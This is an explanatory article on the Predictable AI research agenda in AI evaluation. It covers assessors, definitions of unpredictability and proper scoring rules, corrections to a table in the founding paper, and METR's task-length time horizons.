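# The Predictable Artificial Intelligence Research Agenda

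## What problem does Predictable AI set out to solve?

Predictable AI is a research agenda in AI evaluation. A group of researchers, most of them in Valencia and Cambridge, launched it in 2023. They want people to be able to predict, for each task they give an AI system, whether the result will be correct and safe. The usual way to evaluate a system is to run it on a large collection of test cases and report the average score. A prospective user can use a score of 90% to estimate how many of the next thousand uses will fail, provided those uses resemble the test cases, but not to predict which ones will.

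*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026), the agenda's founding paper, illustrates the problem with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of its journeys. The paper plots each car's results against how winding the road is and how thick the fog is. Car A's results depend on the bends, so a forecaster who knows only how winding the route is can predict fairly well whether A will cope. Car B's results depend on the fog in the same way. Predicting C and D requires both facts. For E and F, no simple formula based on bends and fog predicts the results, and the paper leaves open whether these cars' failures have any pattern at all.

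The six cars have the same score on a leaderboard, but they differ in how well an owner can predict their failures. The owner of A can look at a map before a trip and take the train if the road over the pass has too many hairpins. The owner of F can't tell whether the car will manage a trip until it is under way.

The illustration comes from an earlier paper by some of the same people, *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022), which compared two cars with similar success rates. One was nearly perfect in good visibility but poor on winding roads in heavy fog. The other was fairly unaffected by the weather but liable to crash seemingly at random. The paper also gave a more general reason to distrust averages. Suppose an agent navigating to a reward succeeds in 50 of 100 trials, and then gets 1,000 more trials with the reward directly in front of it. If it passes them all, its success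 rate rises to about 95%, although it navigates no better than before. An average depends on both the system and the tests, so users whose own cases are harder than the tests, or just different, can't infer much from it.

### Provably, probably or predictably valid

Zhou and colleagues contrast their aim with two older ones. One, the ideal in parts of computer science, is to build systems that are *provably* valid. Engineers specify what the system must do, then prove that it does so for every possible input. A provably valid car would complete every journey. They think this aim is no longer feasible for many AI systems, especially general-purpose ones such as chatbots. There is no specification of what a chatbot should do to check it against, and nobody expects it to succeed at everything people ask of it.

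Machine learning researchers have mostly accepted systems that are *probably* valid, which means valid on average. A 99.9% car is much better than the 62.5% car, but it gives the same kind of assurance. It still fails on one journey in a thousand, and its passengers don't know which. That is good enough if a failure means a late parcel, but if it means a crash, passengers would want to know whether their own journey is likely to fail.

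A *predictably* valid system may fail often, so long as people can say precisely and reliably where it will succeed. The agenda's example is an imperfect delivery robot whose operators can anticipate its failures. In the ideal case, car A either copes with a road or does not, and its owner always knows which. The owner still completes 62.5% of planned journeys in the car, as before, but now makes the other 37.5% some other way, when they would previously have ended in breakdowns or accidents. Predictability does not by itself make the car drive better, but it lets the owner avoid using the car where it would fail, which usually does much less harm than the failure would.

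### The terms

In this literature, an *instance* is one case of a task, such as a single journey or, for the task of adding two numbers, the sum "712+123=". *Validity* is how good the outcome is on whatever measure the people concerned have chosen. A passenger may care whether the car arrives safely, and a student using a chatbot may care whether it answers a homework question correctly. A *validity indicator* is the specific outcome that someone sets out to predict. Correctness and safety are the obvious candidates, but Zhou and colleagues would also accept fairness, energy consumption or response time.

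The *base system* is the AI system that does the original task, such as the software that drives a car. An *assessor* is a separate model that predicts how well the base system will do on a given instance. It bases its predictions on a record of past instances and how each one turned out, and it need not be able to do the task itself. One of the paper's examples is a filter that inspects each request to a chatbot and judges whether the chatbot should be allowed to reply, by estimating whether the reply would break the provider's safety rules.

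Two kinds of uncertainty limit what any assessor can do. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data or a better model could in principle remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that no knowledge removes. With a bent coin, the epistemic uncertainty is about how strongly it favours heads, which a few hundred tosses will settle. Once we know it lands heads 70% of the time, the next toss is still uncertain, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. A driver who hasn't checked the forecast for the mountain pass has epistemic uncertainty about fog, while whether another car will suddenly swerve an hour into the trip is, for practical purposes, aleatoric.

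### Why predict validity and not behaviour

Zhou and colleagues propose predicting the validity of an AI system's outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car will arrive safely, rather than each turn of the wheel or each word of a reply. This is partly because detailed behaviour is too hard to predict. What a car does depends on other drivers and pedestrians, whose actions nobody can forecast across a whole journey, and modern AI systems often have randomness of their own. Zhou and colleagues rate the epistemic part of the problem, which comes from missing knowledge, as very hard for the surroundings, hard for the AI system's own behaviour, and "potentially predictable" for validity. The aleatoric part, which comes from randomness, never disappears, but they argue that it is smaller for validity because many different sequences of turns and stops end in a safe arrival.

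"Predictable Artificial Intelligence" also argues that full prediction would often be undesirable. People ask an AI system for a wedding invitation or a magazine illustration because they don't already have one. If a couple could predict their invitation word for word, they would not need to ask for it. They would still like to know beforehand whether it will be usable. Similarly, a passenger in a self-driving car wants to leave the choice of lane to the car and be sure of getting home.

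In a talk at Imperial College London in January 2024, José Hernández-Orallo, the paper's senior author, argued that for many AI systems "we should not vainly try to understand what they do", according to Imperial I-X's summary, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. He said researchers should instead explain and predict when and why these systems fail, by modelling validity for each pair of task instance and context of use.

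Because researchers can choose which indicator to predict, they may drift towards the ones that are easy to forecast, which may not be the ones users care about. For example, "the car will reach the destination" is easier to predict than "the car will reach the destination without frightening anybody". Zhou and colleagues warn of a version of this problem, a biased selection of variables "until predictability is found". A claim that a system is predictable therefore means little unless we know which indicator it refers to.

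### What is supposed to depend on it

The authors call predictability "an essential precondition" for five things that people want from AI, and they argue for each with the self-driving car.

In the Predictable AI agenda, passengers *trust* a car when they can use the weather and the state of the road to judge whether it will cope, even if they don't understand its software. Without that ability, they tend to rely on the car too much or too little. *Liability* for damage arises where a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk, so a court has to ask whether anyone could have foreseen an accident on, say, a foggy trip in the mountains. Under the agenda, that question would cover what any available diligent method could have predicted, not only what the designers or the car itself predicted. *Control* means being able to stop, overrule or correct the system. A human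 driver who is supposed to take over in difficult conditions can make matters worse if nothing warns them early enough that such conditions are coming.

*Safety* is the most direct case. One of its main principles is to use a system only where the risk of harm is low, which requires estimating the risk before the journey starts. How well a rule that keeps the car at home when the estimated risk is too high works depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

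The Predictable AI agenda illustrates *alignment*, the question of whether an AI system pursues what people want from it, with an imagined passenger going home after a heavy dinner. The passenger asks for the shortest route, but the car takes a gentle detour because winding roads have made this passenger sick before. Whether the journey is good depends on the passenger as well as the road, so the agenda concludes that a predictor of validity must take the user and the context into account.

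These arguments rest on examples, and some are stronger than others. Liability and safety depend on predictability almost by definition, since nobody can act on a risk that nobody could foresee. The alignment example supports a narrower point about how to build predictors, which is that they need information about users. It doesn't show that a car must be predictable to serve its passenger well, and the car in the example seems to do so without being predictable.

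### From assessors to a journal article

The idea of an assessor predates the agenda. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) proposed that evaluators not only average test results but also use them to train an assessor, a model that estimates how a given system will behave on a new problem. It suggested that every deployed AI system come with its own assessor.

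In late 2022 Hernández-Orallo was already giving talks on the theme. His web page lists "Don't Trust Your AI System: Model Its Validity Instead" in November and another talk, on predicting validity, at the University of Leeds in December. On 20 December he announced the Predictable AI initiative to the AI Evaluation mailing list, in Schellaert's (2022) thread *What's Happening in AI Evaluation (Before the End of the Year)*. He described evaluation as a problem of inference, in which the evaluator should use test results to work out how a system will behave under new conditions.

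The launch event took place on 8 March 2023. Two Cambridge centres, one of them the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), organised it with two Valencian institutes, and the invited speakers included people from DeepMind, Microsoft Research and the European Commission. According to the programme in CSER's *Predictable AI*, the morning was on "Predictable AI Systems", with sessions on evaluation, assessors and uncertainty. The afternoon, on "Predictable AI Futures", covered future risks, liability and scaling laws (the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size and training). The agenda still covers both topics, since Zhou and colleagues define predictability broadly enough to include a single user's request and the state of the whole field years from now. But they say they draw more of their examples from particular uses, where they see a clearer break with existing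 practice and more immediate benefits.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* received the paper on 2 October 2023, and the fifteen authors posted a preprint the same month. They revised the paper over the next two years, and the journal accepted it on 26 January 2026 for volume 353.

The first version of the paper went straight from discussing who should make the predictions to listing open challenges. A later version put four scenarios between these parts, most of them with results from published experiments, along with a section on the trade-off between how good a system is and how predictable it is. The journal version has seven scenarios, with the three new ones covering people's beliefs about what AI can do, ratings of what each task demands, and the time that software tasks take human experts. It also moved the contrast between provable, probable and predictable validity up into the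 abstract.

The journal article's conclusion also omits a proposal for regulation that ended the first version. The proposal was that an AI system should be allowed to operate only if people can anticipate its validity, and that oversight agencies might run monitors with the power to halt it. Hernández-Orallo still held this view in January 2024, when he told his audience at Imperial that every deployed system should have to run under a capability profile or an assessor. The article's conclusion refers to better assurances about performance, safety and suitability for deployment, but leaves open what anyone should be obliged to do with them.

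### Two strengths of claim

"Predictable Artificial Intelligence" argues in its abstract that predictability is crucial for trust, liability, control, alignment and safety, "and thus should be prioritised over performance". This sentence is almost the same in the preprint and the journal version. The introduction makes the more modest claim that, "all else being equal, more predictable AI systems are preferable".

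The six cars illustrate only the modest thesis, because Zhou and colleagues gave them equal averages. Few people would choose F over A. But suppose a seventh car, G, succeeds on 80% of journeys and its failures are as hard to foresee as F's. The modest thesis doesn't help a buyer choose between A and G, because all else is no longer equal. The abstract's claim, taken literally, favours A, but it would also favour a car that fails on every journey. Zhou and colleagues recognise this difficulty in their section on trade-offs, where they point out that a model that always fails is fully predictable. They add that they would ultimately like useful systems together with a good predictor of the results.

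## How is predictability defined and measured?

Zhou and colleagues define AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators of present and future AI ecosystems". To measure it, they have to decide which cases to include, which predictors to allow, and how heavily to penalise a wrong prediction.

An *ecosystem*, in their simplest setting, is a probability distribution $\mathcal{E}$ over triples $\langle i,s,u\rangle$, where $i$ is an instance, $s$ a system and $u$ a user. In the driving example these are a journey, a car with its software, and a passenger. The same car may take the same passenger safely along the same road one day and fail the next, so each triple has its own distribution of outcomes, $p(v\mid\langle i,s,u\rangle)$, where $v$ is a possible value of validity. The *expected validity* $\mathbb{V}$ is the average over all of this:

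$$\mathbb{V}(p,\mathcal{E}) = \mathbb{E}_{\langle i,s,u\rangle\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\int v\;p(v\mid\langle i,s,u\rangle)\,dv\right]$$

The integral averages over the possible outcomes of one journey, and the $\mathbb{E}$ in front of it averages over the journeys, cars and passengers that make up $\mathcal{E}$. If validity is 1 for a safe arrival and 0 otherwise, the integral is the chance of a safe arrival and $\mathbb{V}$ is the ordinary success rate, which was 62.5% for each of the six cars.

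*Unpredictability*, written $\mathbb{Q}$, is the smallest average penalty that any allowed predictor can achieve:

$$\mathbb{Q}=\min\big\{\bar S(\hat p):\hat p\in\mathcal{F}_b\big\},\qquad\text{where}\quad\bar S(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}\big[S\big(\hat p(V\mid i,s,u),\,v\big)\big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. A predictor $\hat p$ (an assessor, for example) takes a triple and gives a probability for each value that the validity $V$ might take. The journey then happens, with outcome $v$. The scoring rule $S$ compares the forecast with the outcome and returns a penalty. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages this penalty over triples drawn from $\mathcal{E}$ and outcomes drawn from $p$, which gives the predictor's average penalty $\bar S(\hat p)$. The $\min$ takes the lowest average penalty among the predictors in $\mathcal{F}_b$, a family of predictors that can be trained and evaluated within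 a budget $b$. If $\mathbb{Q}$ is 0, some predictor in the family always gives the actual outcome a probability of 1.

### Predictable by whom, and from what

According to Zhou and colleagues, $\mathbb{Q}$ depends on the problem, the systems working on it, the validity indicator, and the family of predictors. For the six cars, they use the family of logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability, and $b$ is the number of features a predictor may use. Car A has low unpredictability with $b=1$, while cars C and D need $b=2$. For cars E and F, a richer family or a third feature might lower $\mathbb{Q}$.

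Adding predictors to the family can only lower $\mathbb{Q}$ or leave it unchanged, because the minimum is then taken over more candidates. Any claim that a system is unpredictable is therefore provisional. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors, points out that errors that at first look aleatoric can turn out to be epistemic once someone finds a pattern in them.

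In practice, evaluators can't search a whole family of predictors for the best one, so they train one or a few assessors and average the penalty over a finite set of test cases. Apart from sampling error, the result is an upper limit on $\mathbb{Q}$, because the best predictor in the family does at least as well as any they trained. A low measured penalty is therefore good evidence that a system is predictable, but a high one may only mean that the assessor was poor.

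$\mathbb{Q}$ also depends on which cases are included. Zhou and colleagues give the example of GPT-5 answering requests from one user, Alice, with no memory between requests. $\mathbb{Q}$ then measures how hard it is to predict whether GPT-5 will serve Alice well, given the kinds of things she asks. It could be quite different for all users' requests taken together.

### Scoring a forecast

The penalty $S$ has to encourage honest forecasts. Suppose a car has a 70% chance of arriving and the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.3 if the car arrives and 0.7 if it doesn't, which averages 0.42. A forecast of 100% gets a penalty of 0 or 1, which averages only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

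A *proper scoring rule* removes the incentive. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster who believes the probabilities are $Q$ can never expect a lower penalty by announcing something else. The rule is *strictly* proper if the forecaster expects a higher penalty from every other announcement. Zhou and colleagues require a strictly proper rule in their definition and give two examples.

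The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. For $N$ forecasts $f_t$ and outcomes $o_t$, where $o_t$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure,

$$B=\frac1N\sum_{t}(f_t-o_t)^2 .$$

To see why it is strictly proper, let $q$ be the true chance of success and $f$ the forecast. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-f)^2+(1-q)f^2=(f-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when $f=q$. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. It is the aleatoric uncertainty under this rule, the part of the score due to chance, and it equals the best expected Brier score any forecaster can achieve. For an event with probability 0.7, that score is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. This minimum is highest, at 0.25, for a fair coin, and is 0 only when the outcome is certain.

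The other example is *log-loss*, also called the logarithmic score:

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{t}\big[o_t\log f_t+(1-o_t)\log(1-f_t)\big]$$

The journal article has a minus sign between the two terms where this formula has a plus. The minus must be a misprint, because it would reward a forecaster without limit for confidently predicting successes that didn't happen. The article's appendix uses the correct form when it gives the best possible log-loss for the 0.7 event as about 0.61.

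Both rules favour honest forecasts, but they treat overconfidence differently. If an assessor gives a car a 90% chance of not breaking down and it does break down, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the log-loss is 2.3. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty rises only to about 1, while the log-loss triples to 6.9. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so anyone reporting a value of $\mathbb{Q}$ should also name the rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards, where higher is better, but most of the more recent literature, including the Predictable AI papers, treats them as penalties.

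### Two cars with the same average

Two more cars each complete 62.5% of their journeys. Half the journeys are on straight roads and half on winding ones. Car H (for hairpins) always succeeds on straight roads but only 25% of the time on winding ones. Car R (for random) has a 62.5% chance of success on either kind of road.

Suppose the family contains a predictor that receives the type of road and can give a different probability for each. For car H, the best forecasts are 100% on straight roads, with no penalty, and 25% on winding roads, with an average penalty of $0.25\times0.75=0.1875$. Each type makes up half the journeys, so

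$$\mathbb{Q}_H=\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times0.1875\approx0.094 .$$

For car R, the type of road is no help. The best forecast is always 62.5%, and

$$\mathbb{Q}_R=0.625\times0.375\approx0.234 .$$

If the predictor doesn't receive the type of road, its best prediction for car H is also 62.5% every time, and H's unpredictability rises to 0.234, even though the car and its journeys are the same. Conversely, suppose that H fails on winding roads exactly when it is foggy. A predictor that receives both the type of road and whether it is foggy would then bring $\mathbb{Q}_H$ down to 0, and the 0.094 that looked like chance would have been due to missing information.

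A forecast of 62.5% on every journey is perfectly *calibrated* for both cars. Calibration means that forecasts match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the journeys given a 70% chance of success do succeed. Evaluators often measure it with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the forecasts into bins, measure the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the actual success rate, and average these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. An assessor that always forecasts the overall success rate has an ECE of 0, but its forecasts don't help an owner decide which journeys to avoid.

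For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as maximising *sharpness* subject to calibration. Sharp forecasts concentrate on a narrow range of outcomes, so for a yes-or-no event they lie close to 0 or 1. For car H, forecasts of 100% and 25% are as well calibrated as a constant 62.5%, but sharper. The Brier score rewards both qualities.

### The complaint-routing table

The journal article defines a second measure, *predictability*, written $\mathbb{P}$. This is the probability that the best predictor in the family gives the correct yes-or-no answer about whether the system will be valid on a given instance, so higher is better. For car H, the best predictor outputs "yes" on straight roads and "no" on winding ones, and is right 87.5% of the time. For car R, it always outputs "yes" and is right 62.5% of the time.

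Zhou and colleagues apply this measure to a system that must send each consumer complaint to one of five departments, to which 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of complaints belong. They consider four routers: one that always picks the fourth department, one that picks at random with equal chances, one that is always right, and one that is always wrong. They allow all computable predictors and assume that the task has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.30, from which they derive a ceiling of 0.70 on predictability.

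Two of the four printed values don't follow from the definition.

| Router | Success rate | Predictability as printed | Predictability by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fourth department | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random router has a one-in-five chance of being right on every complaint, so a predictor that always answers "invalid" is right $1-0.20=80\%$ of the time. No predictor can do better, because nothing about a complaint changes the router's chance of being right. The printed 0.20 is the score for always answering "valid", which is the worst policy.

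The constant router is right only when a complaint belongs to the fourth department, which happens 15% of the time. A predictor that always answers "invalid" is therefore right $1-0.15=85\%$ of the time, which is above the supposed ceiling of 70%. A predictor that can recognise some of the fourth department's complaints does better. It could reach 100% if those complaints are always recognisable and the only uncertainty is which of the other four departments the remaining complaints belong to.

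The two printed values, 0.20 and 0.70, are correct answers to other questions. The first is how often one can guess which department the random router will pick. By that measure, the constant router would score 1.00, because it always picks the same department. The second is how often the best reader of a complaint can name the correct department. That value is 0.70 for every router, including the random one, so neither measure gives both printed values.

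The 0.70 may come from a remark later in the article that predicting where a constant classifier fails "would require learning the original classification problem". This is true if the predictor has to be perfect. But the predictor only has to decide whether a complaint belongs to the fourth department, so it can confuse the first department with the second without harm. 0.70 also can't be a general ceiling, because the router that is always wrong scores 1.00 in the table. The journal published the table in this form on 30 January 2026, and no correction seems to have appeared.

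Zhou and colleagues conclude from the table that validity and predictability are different things, and the always-wrong router is enough to show this. They also conclude that a system's own randomness makes it harder to predict. The corrected numbers still support this, but the gap between the constant and random routers is somewhere between 5 and 20 percentage points, not 50 as in the table.

### Systems that always fail, and the base-rate problem

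The always-wrong router is perfectly predictable because a predictor that always answers "invalid" is never wrong. The same holds for $\mathbb{Q}$. If a system produces the worst outcome on every instance, any family that contains the constant forecast of that outcome reaches a penalty of 0. A system that always succeeds has the same unpredictability. Zhou and colleagues therefore want evaluators to consider $\mathbb{V}$ and $\mathbb{Q}$ together, for instance through accuracy-rejection curves or a "validity envelope", the largest set of cases in which a system is both good enough and predictable enough.

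An assessor can get a low (good) Brier score just because the system it assesses usually fails or usually succeeds. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that an assessor which always predicts the system's success rate $q$ gets a Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for a system that succeeds half the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. An assessor with a Brier score of 0.09 has therefore learned a good deal about a system that succeeds half the time, but may have learned nothing about which instances a system with a 90% success rate fails on.

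This affects the agenda's contrast between probably and predictably valid systems. If the 99.9% car fails at random, its unpredictability is $0.999\times0.001$, or about 0.001, roughly a ninetieth of car H's. It is therefore far more predictable by the formula, yet only the owner of H can avoid every failure, by keeping to straight roads. $\mathbb{Q}$ measures the remaining uncertainty about outcomes, but testing whether a predictor can separate failures from successes requires a measure that accounts for the base rate.

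Weather forecasters have long faced this problem, because rain is easier to forecast in some places than in others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of cases mix up how predictable the cases were and how good the forecaster was. Meteorologists therefore use *skill scores*, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. The reference is usually the long-run average for the place and season. With the Brier score $B$ and the system's success rate $q$ as the reference forecast, the skill is $1-B/[q(1-q)]$. The best predictor of car H has a skill of $1-0.094/0.234=0.6$. The best predictors of car R and of the car that fails once in a thousand trips both have a skill of 0. Skill scores are generally not proper, so a forecaster may improve its score slightly by reporting a probability other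 than the one it believes. For the Brier version, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, took a different route and built the adjustment into the scoring rule. Standard rules are symmetric, treating a 10% chance as the mirror image of a 90% chance, with the hardest case at one half. His asymmetric rules move the hardest case elsewhere, which makes scores from different situations more comparable, and he tried one of them on rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the quadratic version, with the hardest case at the language model's average accuracy $c$. For a forecast $a$, the score on one instance is

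$$\frac{(1-c)^2-(1-a)^2}{D}\ \text{ after a success,}\qquad \frac{c^2-a^2}{D}\ \text{ after a failure,}$$

where $D$ is $(1-c)^2$ if the forecast is above $c$, and $c^2$ otherwise. They then average over instances. Always forecasting $c$ scores 0, a perfect assessor scores 1, and a negative score means that the assessor did worse than quoting the average.

When the forecast equals the true chance, the expected score on an instance is the square of the fraction of the distance the forecast moves from $c$ towards certainty (0% or 100%). On straight roads, the forecast for car H moves all the way from 62.5% to 100% and scores 1. On winding roads, it moves from 62.5% to 25%, which is 60% of the way to 0%, and scores $0.6^2=0.36$. The average of the two scores is 0.68.

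The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the forecast probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. For car H, 80% of the successes happen on straight roads and have a forecast of 100%. The other successes and all the failures have a forecast of 25%, so the AUROC is $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=0.9$. For car R, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the success rate, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues use the AUROC to compare assessors for models of different accuracy. The AUROC is undefined for a system that always fails, because there are no successes to compare.

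| Best predictor that receives the road type | Car H | Car R |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the car | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.094 | 0.234 |
| Log-loss (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Correct yes-or-no answers | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier skill score | 0.60 | 0 |
| Winkler's score | 0.68 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 |

An assessor can have a high AUROC even when its probabilities are far from the true success rates. Suppose it gives car H a 2% chance of success on straight roads and a 1% chance on winding ones. The order is still correct, so the AUROC is still 0.9, but the Brier score is 0.60, far worse than the 0.234 from always predicting the average success rate. An owner who rejects journeys with less than a 50% chance of success would reject all of them. Anyone who uses forecasts in a rejection rule with a fixed threshold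 should therefore check calibration as well as AUROC.

### Histories and horizons

The formulas so far treat each journey as a single event, unaffected by earlier ones. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues extend them to many systems and users over time. The ecosystem at time $t$ becomes a set of instances, systems and users, together with a record of who interacts with what. The history $\mathsf{H}_{\le t}$ contains all the ecosystems up to and including time $t$, plus the outputs and validity values observed before $t$. The predictor's job is now to forecast validity $h$ steps ahead:

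$$\mathbb{Q}=\min\big\{\bar S_h(\hat p):\hat p\in\mathcal{F}_b\big\},\qquad\text{where}\quad\bar S_h(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}\big[S\big(\hat p(V_{t+h}\mid\mathsf{H}_{\le t}),\,v\big)\big]$$

The average is now taken over histories, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{H}_{\le t}$, and over the outcomes $v$ that follow them. The number of steps $h$ is the *prediction horizon*, which may be zero. The simpler formula is the special case with one time step, one instance, one system and one user. The appendix distinguishes two sources of randomness. The systems and users may behave differently from one run to the next, and the validity indicator may vary even for an identical history, especially when people supply the ratings, since two passengers may rate the same ride differently.

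One of the paper's questions is how likely a car is to keep succeeding if its last five trips went well. If the car's journeys are independent, like R's, past trips don't help predict the next one. But suppose that R's failures depend on its state of repair. In half of all weeks it is in good repair and always arrives, and in the other half it is in bad repair and arrives 25% of the time. Someone who considers each journey in isolation still gives it a 62.5% chance of success and can't get the Brier score below 0.234. Someone with the week's log can predict much better. A single failure proves that the car is in bad repair. A car in bad repair would succeed five times in a row only about once in a thousand tries ($0.25^5$), so after five good trips the sixth is almost certain to go well.

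The advantage disappears at longer horizons. If the car's condition next week is independent of its condition this week, the log doesn't help predict a trip eight days away, and the best forecast goes back to 62.5%.

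## What can be predicted, how far ahead, and by whom?

The formula for $\mathbb{Q}$ applies to almost any forecast about AI whose outcome can eventually be measured. Zhou and colleagues classify these forecasts by their target, by how the forecaster frames the problem, and by who or what makes the prediction.

The target of a prediction is a validity indicator. This can be correctness, safety or another of the indicators mentioned earlier, but it can also be a game score or a benefit to the user, such as working hours saved. A program can check some indicators within a second. Others take months to show up and need human judges, so there are far fewer records of their past outcomes.

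### Framing the problem

A predictor's *input features* may include information that the base system never receives, such as a rating of how complex or garbled a request is. Other systems' results also help, because a weaker system may well fail on a request if stronger systems fail on similar ones.

*Anticipative* predictors make predictions before the base system runs, and *reactive* ones do so afterwards, using its output. Having the output makes prediction easier, especially for safety. But it requires a run that may be wasted, and the prediction comes too late if the system is an agent that can delete files or spend money while it works.

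*Granularity* is the level at which the forecast applies. A forecast may cover one instance, one system and one user, or an average over many of each. A fleet manager with a good predictor for single journeys can average its forecasts to estimate the whole fleet's success rate, but can't derive a forecast for a particular journey from the fleet's rate.

Forecasts also differ in how far ahead they extend and in whether they concern existing or hypothetical systems. A predictor that takes a model's size and training compute as inputs can make forecasts about a model nobody has trained, so developers can compare designs before paying to train one.

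The predictor can be a person, the base system, or an external model. A user who avoids asking a chatbot for something it would probably get wrong is making a prediction, and so is an expert who answers a questionnaire about AI progress. The base system can estimate its own chance of success, although this often requires running it first. External models include assessors, moderation filters, curves fitted to past results, and language models prompted for a forecast.

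Five of the paper's ten examples show how differently these choices can combine:

| Case | Target | Input features | Granularity | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data wrangling | Correct output | The text, the language model's design | One task, one model | Just before the run |
| Content moderation | Reply within the safety policy | The prompt, past replies to similar prompts | One prompt, one model | Just before the reply |
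| Assistant in a software firm | Working hours saved | Tasks, programmers, the assistant | Many tasks and users | Six months |
| User dependency | Loss of independent ability | A user's requests and profile | A long series of requests | Long term |
| Next frontier model | Accuracy on benchmarks | Compute, data, model size | Many tasks, models not yet trained | Before training |

A team doing data wrangling, which means putting messy text, forms and spreadsheets into a uniform format, has four language models at different prices. For each case, it wants to use the cheapest model that will get it right, or to skip the case if none will. Only an anticipative predictor, which predicts success before a model runs, is much use here, because running all four models to see which succeeds would cost more than always using the best one.

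Content moderation has almost the same structure, with a different target. The chatbot filter described earlier is anticipative, but a provider could also use a reactive one, which checks the finished reply before the user sees it.

User dependency is much harder to predict. Long-term chatbot users adapt their requests to what has worked before, so each request depends on earlier ones. The outcome to predict is a score on an expert-designed questionnaire about how far the user has lost the ability to solve problems alone. Scientists might need long-term studies to collect these scores, whereas a data wrangling team can collect thousands of outcomes in an afternoon.

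### Success and the length of a task

One of the best-known predictors of AI success uses a single feature: how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, developed it for AI agents, which here means language models with tools that let them work through many steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each agent about eight times per task, and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

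$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad\frac{p}{1-p}=\Big(\frac{h}{t}\Big)^{\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success, $t$ is the human time, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. Fitting the model gives $h$ and $\beta$. When $t=h$, the agent has a 50% chance of success, so $h$ is called its *50% time horizon*. This measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not the time the agent takes or the agenda's prediction horizon.

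The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to $\beta=\ln 4/\ln 5\approx0.86$. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would then succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 88% of 12-minute tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks. If the curve held that far, 99% reliability would require tasks of about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

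Zhou and colleagues explain the curve by accumulated risk. If each step has a similar chance of going wrong, longer tasks offer more chances to fail. This can only be part of the explanation, because a constant failure rate gives $p=2^{-t/h}$, for which the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon rather than a fifth. The curve becomes flatter if some tasks are riskier per minute than others. For example, if failure rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, average success is exactly $1/(1+t/h)$, which is METR's curve with $\beta=1$ and has an 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon. Differences between tasks of equal length therefore probably explain part of the gentle slope, and Kwa and colleagues found that such tasks vary widely in difficulty for AI.

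Human time is still a good predictor for a single number. Its logarithm accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. But difficulty doesn't rise with human time as evenly as the formula implies. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting difficulty rise with human time in whatever pattern fitted best. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so an advance from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much smaller than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the standard curves under a set of proper scoring rules.

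### Where the trend has gone

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 207 days. By extrapolating this trend, they estimated that models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

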